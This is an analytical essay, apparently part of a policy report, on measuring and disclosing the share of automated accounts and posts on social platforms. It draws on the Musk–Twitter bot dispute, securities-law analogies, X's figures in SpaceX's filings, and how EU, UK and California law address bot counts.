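Musk's lawyers sent Twitter a termination letter on 8 July 2022, and Twitter sued him in the Delaware Court of Chancery to make him complete the purchase. In his counterclaims, Musk estimated that 33 percent of "visible" accounts in the first week of July were false or spam, which his team converted into at least 10 percent of mDAU. His team had run accounts from Twitter's live stream of public tweets through Botometer, the tool whose validity researchers were already disputing. Twitter replied that Musk was using neither its data nor its definition, and that Botometer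 had rated Musk's own account as likely to be a bot earlier that year.

Two other estimates came from firms that Musk had hired to analyse the accounts. At a hearing in September, Twitter's lawyer said that Cyabra had put the share of false or spam accounts at 11 percent and CounterAction had put it at 5.3 percent. He argued that neither result supported Musk's public statements. Musk's post of 17 May relied on another estimate, from the marketing research company SparkToro. It had examined about 44,000 public accounts that had tweeted in the previous 90 days and judged 19.42 percent of them to be fake or spam.

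| Estimate | Share | Accounts it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, every quarter | Below 5% | mDAU, after Twitter removed the spam it had already found | Human reviewers with public and private data |
| SparkToro, May 2022 | 19.42% | Public accounts that had tweeted within 90 days | Software that scores public signs |
| Musk's counterclaims, July 2022 | 33% | Visible accounts in one week | Botometer |
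| Musk's counterclaims, converted | At least 10% | mDAU | The Botometer result applied to a larger base |
| Cyabra | 11% | Unclear | Unclear |
| CounterAction | 5.3% | Unclear | Unclear |

Much of the gap between 5 and 33 percent arises because the first is a share of mDAU, which includes the many people who only read, and the second is a share of visible accounts. Musk's two figures, 33 percent of visible accounts and 10 percent of mDAU, imply about three visible accounts for every ten in mDAU. At that ratio, SparkToro's 19.42 percent, nearly four times Twitter's 5 percent ceiling, becomes roughly 6 percent of mDAU. The conversion is rough because SparkToro covered 90 days rather than one, and Twitter may have already excluded some of the accounts SparkToro flagged.

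The estimates also count different things. SparkToro treated an account as fake or spam if no person regularly wrote its tweets or read its timeline, which would include a harmless news feed. Botometer detects signs of automation, so it may miss a fake profile run by hand, which Twitter's reviewers were supposed to catch. A lawyer's argument made the Cyabra and CounterAction figures public, but they cannot be compared with the others without a published sample and definition. CounterAction's 5.3 percent is close to Twitter's estimate, but the similarity would mean little if the two figures described different populations.

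In August, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the presiding judge, called Musk's wider requests for data "absurdly broad" but ordered Twitter to hand over the records of the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the last quarter of 2021. The order came close to making an independent check possible, because Musk's experts could label the same accounts again and see how often they agreed with Twitter's reviewers. Quinn Emanuel cites Segal's testimony that, for months before the order, Twitter had withheld what Musk needed to verify the 5 percent figure.

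In early October, about two weeks before the trial was due to start, Musk agreed to buy Twitter at the original price. He later testified that he did so because he thought the Delaware judge was biased against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Misled Twitter Investors Before 2022 Buyout, Jury Says* (2026). The case ended without a ruling on the number of spam accounts. A trial might not have produced one either, because Twitter had described its figure as a judgement that might be too low, and an error would have released Musk from the merger agreement only if it was extremely damaging to the company.

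### Zatko's allegations

Peiter Zatko, a well-known security specialist, was Twitter's head of security until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That summer he filed a whistleblower complaint with American authorities, and the press published it on 23 August. Most of it concerned weak security, but it also dealt with the spam estimate.

Zatko alleged that senior managers did not want to measure bots properly because they feared that an accurate number would damage the company's image and value. He said executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for raising mDAU, but nothing comparable for reducing spam. When he asked the head of site integrity in 2021 how many spam bots there were, the head replied, "we don't really know". Zatko accepted that Twitter had a reason to keep bots out of mDAU, since advertisers use it to judge their campaigns. He objected that the 5 percent figure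 covered only mDAU and left out millions of other active accounts.

Twitter called this a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and lacking context, said that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and described the timing as opportunistic. As a former employee in a dispute with the company, Zatko had reasons to present it badly, but he had also been in a position to know. His allegation and Twitter's estimate could both be true, because a company can estimate the spam within mDAU reasonably well and have no idea how much there is on the whole platform. Anyone who took the 5 percent figure to describe all of Twitter was mistaken, and the company's filings did little to prevent that mistake.

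### The investors' suit

Shareholders who had sold between 13 May and 4 October 2022 sued Musk in federal court in San Francisco. They said he had used the spam issue to push down the share price so he could escape or renegotiate the deal. The jury reached its verdict on 20 March 2026, and Judge Charles Breyer ruled on Musk's challenge to it on 6 July.

| Claim | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Post of 13 May, that the deal was on hold | Liable | Upheld |
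| Remark of 16 May that "probably 20 percent" of users were fake or spam | Not liable | Not in dispute |
| Post of 17 May, that the deal could not move forward | Liable | Set aside |
| A scheme lasting months to depress the share price | Not liable | Not in dispute |

Breyer set out his reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026). The 13 May post was false because the deal was not on hold. Musk had not told his bankers, his lawyers or Twitter to stop work, and one of the bankers testified that the post surprised her. The claim over the 17 May post failed because the shareholders had not proved that the post cost anyone money. The market had not reacted to it, and their expert declined to say that it had kept the price down.

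The jury worked out how much Musk's statements had depressed the share price on each trading day, but it did not set total damages, which depend on the claims that shareholders submit. One of the shareholders' lawyers has estimated the total at $2.6 billion, and Breyer added interest from October 2022 to the final judgment of April 2026. On 23 November Musk asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to overturn the verdict. He argues that nothing links the fall in the price to a falsehood in his post, and that the judge should not have let the shareholders sue as a group, because many probably did not rely on the post when they sold. The court has not yet ruled.

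### What the verdict decided

The post that survives asserted that a deal was on hold, and Breyer's reasons for calling it false do not depend on what share of mDAU was spam. News reports often merge the verdict with the argument about bots. Bloomberg Government, for instance, reported that the jury found Musk had misled shareholders when he posted that Twitter "had too many fake accounts", which makes the verdict sound like a defence of the 5 percent figure.

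The jury's rejection of the shareholders' claim over Musk's "probably 20 percent" remark doesn't support his number either. To win on that remark, the shareholders had to prove that it was false and important to investors, that Musk knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that it caused losses. The jury did not say which of these the shareholders failed to prove.

The court came closest to addressing the 5 percent figure when it considered Musk's state of mind. He admitted that he had believed before signing that Twitter had more bots than it reported, and that he knew mDAU included many people who read without posting. Asked whether he was using the wrong denominator, he answered that he was using "the number that people can experience". Breyer treated this as evidence that the jury could have seen the bots as a pretext. Musk's answer was a reasonable description of what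 users care about, because what they see comes from the accounts that post, but he was wrong to present that measure as a refutation of Twitter's.

The share price is weak evidence of how investors valued the estimate. Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026) reports the shareholders' argument that Musk's first post caused the shares to fall 18 percent over two trading days, but investors were reacting to the risk of losing the $54.20-a-share offer. The shareholders' expert found no mention of SparkToro's estimate in the news stories and analyst reports he reviewed from those days. He found a significant fall when Zatko's complaint came out, but the complaint's security allegations could account for it.

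Twitter's figure may have been accurate by its own definition, since the company used random samples, several reviewers and private data, as a careful estimate requires. The public could not verify this, because Twitter wrote the definition, chose which accounts to count, employed the reviewers and published only an upper limit. Twitter could have published the actual percentage, its margin of error, the labelling rules and the number of accounts left out of mDAU without exposing anyone's private data. Full verification would also have required relabelling the sample, which needed access that only a court order produced. Two outside reviewers spending five minutes each on all 9,000 accounts would have needed about 1,500 hours in total, less than a year's work for one full-time employee.

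## What copying financial reporting would mean

The fourth premise is that a legal duty modelled on financial reporting would lead platforms to publish honest figures. Financial reporting combines a common standard, fixed periods, a materiality threshold, certification by executives, internal controls, an independent audit, liability and restatement. Twitter published its 5 percent figure in the same filings as its financial statements, but most of the safeguards that made those statements credible did not cover it. Several of these safeguards depend on features of money that automated accounts lack.

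### Where user figures stand now

Listed American companies file a report every quarter and a longer one every year. Their financial statements follow GAAP, the national accounting rules, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on the annual statements. Companies put user numbers outside these statements, usually in management's discussion and analysis, where executives explain the results in their own terms. The auditor reads this section for contradictions with the financial statements but gives no opinion on it.

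The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020) covers performance metrics such as active users. KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020) lists what the SEC expects companies to disclose with each metric: a clear definition, how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. According to the law firm Goodwin (2020), the SEC also wants the required metrics to match, in all material respects, those that executives use to run the company.

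Another law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020), advises companies to check first whether an existing disclosure framework covers a metric and, if one does, to apply it fully. For revenue, that framework is GAAP. No framework covers the automated share, so each company writes its own definition. The SEC's guidance leaves companies largely free to choose their metrics, as long as an omission doesn't make the rest of the report misleading. It does not require an audit or a margin of error.

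### Standard, periods and materiality

A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes GAAP, and the SEC recognises its rules as binding on listed companies. A similar body could define an automated action, list the totals that platforms must report, and decide how reviewers should treat undecided cases. But accounting standards convert everything into money, so a reader can compare a dollar of revenue at Meta with a dollar at Reddit. Posts have no such common unit, since a post may be a video on TikTok and a one-word comment on Reddit. A standard would therefore make a platform's figures comparable with its own past figures, but only loosely comparable with those of other platforms.

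Fixed reporting periods stop companies from choosing flattering dates. Monthly revenue adds up to quarterly revenue, but a platform would have to average the automated share of its activity, and an average can hide a surge before an election, as Twitter's average could have. Platforms could report the highest week alongside the quarterly average. American companies must also report certain events, such as a bankruptcy, within four business days, and platforms could do the same when they uncover a very large network of agents.

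Materiality is harder to transfer. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5 percent of profit is unlikely to matter, although the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on it alone. Suppose a platform with 100 million active accounts reports that 5 percent are automated when the true share is 6 percent. It has overstated its human accounts by about 1 percent, which few investors would care about. It has also missed one in six automated accounts, which could matter a lot to someone studying manipulation. The standard would have to specify whose decisions determine whether an error is material.

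### Signatures and controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. The certification covers the whole report, so Twitter's executives were already certifying the 5 percent figure.

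A signature deters lying only if the signer could know that the statement is false. Because the upper end of an honest range rests on an assumption about undetected agents, an executive could sincerely sign almost any figure within it. Certifying facts that executives can know would be more useful, for example that the sample was random, that nobody changed the labels after seeing the result, and that the company has no internal estimate that differs materially from the published one. If one of these statements were false, the company's own files would contain evidence of it.

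Internal controls are the routines that prevent and catch errors. In a finance department, the employee who approves a payment should not also record it. On a platform, the people who label the sample should not report to managers whose bonuses depend on user growth, and the system should log every change to a label. American law requires controls over everything a listed company discloses. It requires stricter controls over financial statements, and at larger companies an auditor must test them. User figures are subject only to the general requirement. Under those rules, Twitter double-counted linked accounts for three years.

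Stricter controls would probably have caught that error because it was a calculation mistake, but they would help much less when both reviewers mistake an agent for a person.

### Evidence from outside the company

Auditors can check a company's financial statements against records held by others. They can ask its bank to confirm its cash balance and its customers to confirm what they owe. The customers' answers are useful evidence because customers don't want to confirm debts they don't have. The operator of a hidden agent, however, has an incentive to lie, since they would lose their account if they admitted the truth. The platform's own records are usually the only ones available for checking agent activity.

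Some outside records can help check a platform's figures. Developers can confirm the bots they have registered, and payment companies can confirm that an account has a paying subscriber, although a bot's owner can pay too. Census data show the maximum number of people of a given age that a platform could have in a country. These records can expose an impossible user count, but they can't identify which accounts are agents when the count is plausible.

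Defenders of the analogy can reply that financial statements also contain estimates nobody can confirm at the time. Banks estimate how many of their loans will go bad, and insurers estimate claims that customers haven't yet made. Auditors can accept these estimates because borrowers eventually repay or default, and the outcome shows whether last year's estimate was reasonable. Platforms also identify some automated accounts later, when they uncover the networks those accounts belong to. Other automated accounts are never identified, so a platform with poor detection could look as though its estimates had been accurate.

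Platforms could restate past figures when new evidence emerges. A company that finds a material error in past accounts must correct them and warn investors not to rely on the old version. Similarly, a platform could recheck each quarter's sample six months later, using whatever it has learned since. If it first labelled 414 of 9,000 accounts automated and now labels 441, its estimate for that quarter rises from 4.6 to 4.9 percent. The new figure is still too low if some agents remain hidden, but a platform whose figures always rise on review is probably underestimating the current quarter too.

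Accounting rules distinguish errors from changes of estimate. A company restates old accounts if it misused facts it had at the time, but if new information emerges, it adjusts only current and future figures. Almost every revision to a platform's reported share of automated activity would be a change of estimate, so copying the rules exactly would leave most old figures unchanged. A disclosure duty would need to require platforms to revise old figures in both cases. Listed American companies must also recover executive bonuses based on accounts they later restate, but this rule covers financial measures and would not apply to a bonus for raising monetizable daily active users (mDAU).

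### Liability for inflated user numbers

American securities law is lenient towards honest estimates. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in a share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincerely held opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A platform that published an estimate of 5 percent while holding an internal study that found 15 would therefore risk liability, but one that never commissioned such a study would be much safer.

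IRL, an app for planning social events, raised about $170 million in 2021 at a valuation above $1 billion and claimed 20 million monthly users. In June 2023 The Information reported that a board investigation had found that 95 percent of users were automated or from bots, and IRL shut down. SoftBank, the largest investor in the 2021 round, sued to get its money back.

The SEC sued IRL's founder, Abraham Shafi, in July 2024, mainly over hidden spending rather than bots. It alleged that he had told investors the app was growing organically while IRL spent millions of dollars on advertisements that offered people rewards for installing it, and that he had concealed both this spending and personal expenses charged to company cards. The SEC likely focused on spending partly because advertising leaves invoices and payments, while proving how many accounts were automated two or three years earlier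 would require reliable labels for those accounts. The case shows that an unlisted company can face a fraud suit over what it tells investors about its growth.

The other major case concerned Potential Reach, Facebook's estimate of how many people a planned advertisement could reach. In 2017 Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, noticed that Facebook claimed a potential reach of 41 million Americans aged 18 to 24, although the census counted about 31 million. Advertisers sued the following year. They argued that Facebook had presented a count of accounts, including duplicates and fakes, as a count of people, and that this had led them to spend more and pay higher prices. In internal documents that emerged in the case, a product manager wrote that Facebook should never have earned the revenue because it was based on wrong data.

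Facebook answered that Potential Reach was a free estimate and that advertisers paid for results such as displays and clicks. In March 2024 a divided federal appeals court let the advertisers seek damages as a group, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's challenge. The case had taken more than six years to get that far, and the courts had decided who could sue together, not whether the number was false. The advertisers also had two advantages that they would lack in challenging an understated share of automated activity. Facebook had used the word "people", which has a plain meaning, and the advertisers could compare its number with independent census figures.

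Liability would work better if the duty required platforms to break their estimate into factual statements. Proving in court that an estimate of 5 percent should have been 9 percent is hard, much harder than proving that a platform left flagged accounts out of a sample it had described as complete.

### X after the buyout

For about three and a half years, American securities law did not require Twitter, later renamed X, to publish user figures. Its duty to file reports with the SEC ended after Musk took it private in October 2022. X merged into his AI company xAI in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. X's numbers returned to securities filings on 20 May, when SpaceX filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), ahead of its stock-market debut in June.

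The prospectus contains three relevant counts. Their definitions come from the glossary of the revised version, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026).

| Term | Figure | What it counts | What the definition includes about automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported accounts | About 1.3 billion in the year to March 2026 | Human, bot or similar accounts that logged in to X or the chatbot Grok | May include fake, spam or bot accounts if they are active |
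| Monthly active users | About 550 million in March 2026 | Registered users who used X or Grok through a browser or mobile app within 30 days | Nothing |
| Daily posts | About 350 million | Posts, replies, reposts, quotes and media on X, and Grok's interactions with users | May include posts generated by AI or from accounts that AI manages |

None of the definitions comes with an estimate of the spam or automated share, whereas Twitter had given investors an upper limit. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* notes the irony, given Musk's loud complaints about bots, and concludes that the company apparently can't separate out the humans. The filing shows only that SpaceX published no such estimate with these counts, not that X is unable to make one.

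The definition of monthly users covers only people and programs that use a browser or mobile app. It therefore excludes a weather bot that posts only through X's API, as the rules require, but includes a script that breaks the rules by operating the website like a person. X could detect such scripts and remove them from the total, but SpaceX does not state whether it does so. It describes the 550 million monthly users as part of the 1.3 billion supported accounts, a total that may include bots.

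SpaceX's figure of 550 million monthly users also includes people who use only Grok. Social Media Today treated it as X's user count and compared it with the 600 million that X had claimed for the past two years. About 117 million of the 550 million used Grok's AI features, so X's own monthly users probably number between 433 million and 550 million. The 350 million daily posts also can't be compared directly with the 500 million that X reported in 2023, because SpaceX's definition includes Grok's interactions. The daily total appeared in the original SpaceX filing, but the matching paragraph in the amended summary omits it.

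In SpaceX's later reports, X is a small part of a large company. Techdirt's *SpaceX's Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter's Ad Business* (2026) reports that SpaceX includes X's revenue in its AI segment, and that advertising brought in $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from $426 million a year earlier. Nusca (2026), writing in Fortune, put SpaceX's total revenue that quarter at $7.8 billion. Advertising on X was therefore under 5 percent of the total, compared with about 90 percent at Twitter. The billing-software company Ordway reports that the AI segment's key metric in the prospectus is computing capacity rather than X's users. SpaceX's third-quarter report lists subjects on which its forecasts may prove wrong, from Starship launches to a possible combination with Tesla, but the list does not name X.

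An error in X's user count that would have mattered a great deal to Twitter's shareholders may therefore be immaterial to SpaceX's, although just as many people read the posts. SpaceX's shareholders do have one newer reason to care, because the company warns that a decline in the volume or quality of posts on X could affect the development of its AI product, which partly relies on them.

A duty that applies only to listed companies would end whenever a buyer took a platform private, and a materiality test based on the parent company's investors would weaken whenever a larger company bought a platform. The duty could instead apply to each service above a certain number of users, with materiality measured against that service's own totals.

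### Whether platforms would volunteer the figure

A law may be unnecessary if platforms with few bots have reason to prove it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how competition can force sellers to reveal their quality. Suppose advertisers know that four platforms have 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent automated activity, but not which platform has which share. If all four disclose nothing, advertisers assume the average, 9.25 percent, for each. The platforms with 2 and 5 percent gain by proving their figures. Advertisers then assume 15 percent for the two that remain, so the platform with 10 percent also discloses, and advertisers can infer that the last one has 20 percent.

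Economists call this process unravelling, and it works only if buyers can verify the claims. If any platform can announce 2 percent without proof, advertisers learn nothing from the announcement and honest platforms gain nothing by making it, which is roughly the situation today.

Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company's silence is ambiguous when the company may not know the answer. By Zatko's account, Twitter was such a company. A platform that avoids measuring its automated share can stay silent without lying, and outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding bad news.

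Buyers must also be suspicious when a platform leaves out a figure. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had some participants choose whether to reveal a number to others, who then guessed it. Participants with low numbers often withheld them, and the others guessed too high. Professional advertisers may be warier than laboratory participants, but ordinary users are unlikely to draw any conclusion from a missing line in a report.

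The theory suggests a lighter law, under which parliaments would set a standard, authorise auditors and punish false claims, but leave each platform to decide whether to publish. This might be enough for large advertisers, who can take their money elsewhere. It would do less for voters, who don't pay the platform, and nothing about a platform that prefers not to know how much of its activity is automated. A duty to measure would therefore change more than a duty to publish. Both duties depend on the fifth premise, that outsiders can check the figure.

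### A specimen filing

A platform could fit the whole disclosure on one page. The table shows what Example Network, an invented service, might file for one quarter. Its reviewers labelled separate random samples of accounts, posts, reactions and views by people, with 9,000 in each sample. The ranges include sampling error and use the error rates on the fifth line from the bottom.

| Item | Entry |
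|---|---|
| Definition | An action is automated if no person chose it; an account is automated if most of its actions are |
| Active accounts, daily average | 100 million, including detected agents |
| Automated share of active accounts | 5.0% (range 3.6–10.9%) |
| Automated share of posts | 12.0% (range 10.4–25.3%) |
| Automated share of reactions | 15.0% (range 13.4–31.5%) |
| Share of views by people that went to automated posts | 3.0% (range 1.7–6.7%) |
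| Highest week for posts | 16%, in the sixth week |
| Labelled agents | 1.2 million accounts |
| Detected agents left out of user figures given to investors | 1.5 million accounts |
| Accounts removed in the quarter | 40 million, not counting 90 million blocked sign-ups |
| Error rates assumed | Reviewers wrongly label at most 1% of people and recognise at least half of agents |
| Revision | Previous quarter's accounts: 4.6% at first, 4.9% after a second review |
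| Changes of method | None |
| Certification | The samples were random and complete, and the company has no internal estimate outside these ranges |
| Signatures | Chief executive, head of measurement, auditor |

The long upper ranges are the most informative part of the page, because they show how much depends on the assumption that reviewers recognise half of the agents. A platform would be uncomfortable publishing them, and its lawyers would prefer "less than 6 percent". The weekly peak is also uncertain. The 9,000 posts cover 13 weeks, or about 700 a week, so the 16 percent figure has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, and smaller peaks could easily be chance.

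If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every item, the four samples would take about 6,000 hours a quarter, the work of roughly 12 full-time employees. A company the size of Meta could easily afford this, but a small forum could not. Reducing each sample to 1,000 items would cut the work to about 670 hours. The sampling margin on the share of accounts would grow from 0.45 to 1.35 percentage points, a modest loss of precision given that the range already runs from 3.6 to 10.9 percent.

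## What the law already requires, and its limits

Several laws already require platforms to report on themselves, but none of the main ones in the European Union, Britain or the United States requires anything like Example Network's filing. In 2023 Moore noted that plans for regulating platforms mostly did not require audits of user accounts. Under the laws that have taken effect since then, platforms mostly report how many posts and accounts were removed. An American disclosure law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

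### User counts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires all platforms except those run by small companies to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least every six months. A recipient doesn't need an account, as ten Thije and van Hoboken explain in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*, so the count can include someone who only reads public posts. Services that average 45 million or more recipients face additional obligations and pay a supervision fee.

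Platforms may leave bots out of the user numbers they report under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and they don't have to disclose how many they left out. Recital 77, one of the explanatory passages that guide the act's interpretation, allows providers to "discount automated users such as bots or scrapers" if they can do so without further tracking or processing of personal data (Prighter, *Recital 77*). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Deadline day is tomorrow for the DSA user reporting requirement*, European Commission guidance also lets providers discount inauthentic users whom they have the technical means to identify.

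Suppose two platforms each have 47 million monthly recipients in the EU, 3 million of them automated. One counts the bots, reports 47 million and faces the additional obligations. The other excludes them, reports 44 million and avoids those obligations. Neither tells the public about the 3 million bots. A platform near the threshold therefore has an incentive to find bots, although finding them hurts its advertising sales. Facebook and TikTok are too far above the threshold to have this incentive.

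The same recital states that the act does not require providers to track individuals, and Lewis Silkin adds that it doesn't permit them to profile users to avoid double counting. Reviewers who label a random sample need login and device records, so a European disclosure duty would have to explicitly authorise the use of those records.

### Bots as a source of risk

Very large platforms must also assess each year how their services contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. They must consider whether inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service makes these risks worse, and then publish the assessment with confidential material removed. The act doesn't require them to measure how much of their activity is automated, so a platform can discuss bots in its assessment without giving any figures.

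The Commission can still act against a platform over automated accounts. On 3 December 2026 it provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the company for failing to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, "often in an automated way". It adds that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta may reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 percent of Meta's worldwide turnover.

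The Commission reached this finding without estimating what share of activity was automated, which counts against the claim that regulators need that figure. It reports millions of scam advertisements and billions of impressions, but doesn't estimate how many fake accounts posted them. However, if Meta now improves its detection, a regulator without a starting figure will struggle to tell whether the problem has shrunk.

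### The harmonised transparency reports

The DSA also requires platforms to report on how they moderate content, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) standardised these reports. Very large platforms use the same spreadsheet templates to report on January to June and July to December, and publish within two months of the end of each period. The first harmonised reports covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026.

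Transparency reports include the amount of content removed, the number of accounts removed and the accuracy of automated moderation systems, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Transparency Reports*. A completed template from The Knot, a wedding-planning company, lists "Inauthentic accounts" as a subcategory of scams and fraud. This subcategory can include fake profiles that people run by hand, but not a harmless weather bot. Like Facebook's removal count, the resulting figure does not show how many such accounts were present at any one time.

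The required accuracy figures don't fill this gap. If a platform calculates its accuracy from decisions it reversed on appeal, it learns nothing about the agents its software never flagged.

A bot-disclosure law could still copy parts of the system. Platforms must keep their reports online for at least five years, including every earlier version. They may publish a new version to correct errors or reflect a change of method, but must mark it clearly. This resembles restatement in financial reporting, except that the regulation permits but doesn't require platforms to correct old figures.

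### Access for researchers and the case against X

The DSA offers a better way to estimate the share of accounts that are automated, through research access. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Stieffatre's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* explains that the national regulator decides the technical, legal and organisational arrangements. A research team could ask for a random sample of active accounts with their login records and label it, much as Musk's experts could with Twitter's 9,000 accounts. But this would produce a single study rather than a regular series. The platform can also object that releasing the data would endanger its security or trade secrets, and it would most want to protect the signals that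 best identify bots.

Researchers can also request public data, and X's failure to provide it contributed to the first fine under the act. The Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that researchers could no longer gain independent access to the data and that X's application procedures were full of obstacles. X had also failed to maintain an adequate public archive of advertisements.

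The Commission's remaining objection was to X's blue checkmark. EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. An AI agent's operator could presumably buy the mark as easily as anyone else. The Commission treated the checkmark as deceptive design, so its decision did not depend on how many bots X had.

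X's action plan commits it to giving eligible researchers free access to public data, processing their applications faster and no longer forbidding them to scrape that data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points. The changes are due in January 2027, more than three years after the investigation began. X is also challenging the fine, and the US government has announced it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

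This pace matters because the figures that the duty covers go out of date every quarter. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, raises a similar concern about a separate investigation of X, over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users made with its chatbot Grok. She asks what anyone can expect when the harm is more contested if regulators can't enforce the law in that case. The right way to count bots would be much more contested.

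### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation comes closest to requiring platforms to report what share of their activity is automated. It began in 2018 as a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission brought it under the Digital Services Act in July 2025, when its signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Twitter had left in May 2023. The code covers manipulative tactics such as fake accounts, botnets (networks of automated accounts) and purchased reactions. It asks signatories to report how often they find these tactics and to estimate what percentage of all posts and views are related to them.

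This request is for figures similar to the shares of posts and views that a useful disclosure would contain. In practice, Meta's reports under the code give the removal counts and fake-account shares described earlier. Those shares concern false identity rather than automation, and Meta reports them without a range.

Because the code is voluntary, Twitter could leave it just as its new owner was changing how the company dealt with false accounts. The Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join when judging whether a platform has managed its risks, but it can't order the platform to produce the code's figures. A legal duty would therefore add the most for platforms that have not signed the code.

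### Britain's transparency notices and the EU's AI Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require the larger services on its register to publish transparency reports each year. Ofcom chooses the contents from subjects listed in the act, including how common illegal content is and how many users have probably seen it. Foreign interference is a relevant offence under the act, so Ofcom could ask how far posts from a hostile state's fake accounts had spread. Ofcom could not work out from this what share of all posts is automated, because most automated posts break no law.

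The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, due to apply from August 2026, require companies that develop AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty falls on developers and doesn't require platforms to count automated activity. A simple posting script isn't an AI system under the act, and someone running a covert campaign can instruct a freely available model to pose as a person.

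### How California dropped its reporting duty

California's BOT Act applies to whoever uses a bot to mislead people, but the bill originally covered platforms too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) analyses the draft of 14 March 2018, which applied to platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors in the United States. The draft would have required these platforms to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours, decide whether to label or remove the account, and send bimonthly reports to the state's attorney general.

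The draft required platforms to report to the attorney general only the notices they received and the actions they took in response, although Sophos, a security company, described the reports as "detailing bot activity". If users had reported 10,000 accounts and a platform had removed 3,000, the attorney general would have learned those two numbers. Both would have risen whenever users became more suspicious, even if the number of bots stayed the same.

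California lawmakers weakened the duty on platforms and then removed it. A later draft of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1001*, required platforms to provide reports only if the attorney general asked. The bill's author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, then dropped the requirement that platforms identify bots after critics objected that it would burden website operators, according to Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots*. The Senate approved the bill 26 to 10 at the end of May. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms".

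Business groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, opposed the bill. In an April letter, EFF (2018) warned that trolls already got legitimate posts removed by reporting them and would learn to exploit the new system too. EFF worked with Hertzberg's office on the amendments. After the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that the original provision would have threatened anonymity and led platforms to take down lawful human speech.

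EFF objected to labelling or removing accounts in response to complaints. A duty to publish only a total wouldn't require action against any account, so it would avoid most of that objection, though not the objection about cost. The draft put reporting and removal in the same section, and both were dropped.

None of the later American measures described earlier, from the Texas labelling bill to the federal Bots Research Act, would produce a count.

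| Law, code or draft | What it requires | What the public learns about automation |
|---|---|---|
| DSA user counts | Average monthly recipients in the EU | Nothing, since platforms may discount bots without reporting how many |
| DSA risk assessments | An analysis that considers automated exploitation | A description, with no required figure |
| DSA transparency reports | Moderation figures by category | A removal count for inauthentic accounts |
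| DSA researcher access | Data for approved projects | A share, if researchers request a suitable sample |
| Code of Conduct on Disinformation | Figures on manipulative tactics, from signatories only | Removal counts and, from Meta, a share of fake accounts |
| Online Safety Act | Whatever Ofcom requests from a fixed list of subjects | Nothing directly |
| AI Act | Notice to people who interact with AI | Nothing |
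| BOT Act as passed | Disclosure by the person who uses a bot | Nothing |
| BOT Act draft of March 2018 | Reports to the attorney general | Nothing directly, since the state would have received only counts of complaints and responses |

### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment protects the speech of companies as well as people, and American courts treat a law that forces someone to speak much like a law that silences them. If the government dictates a particular message, a court normally applies strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

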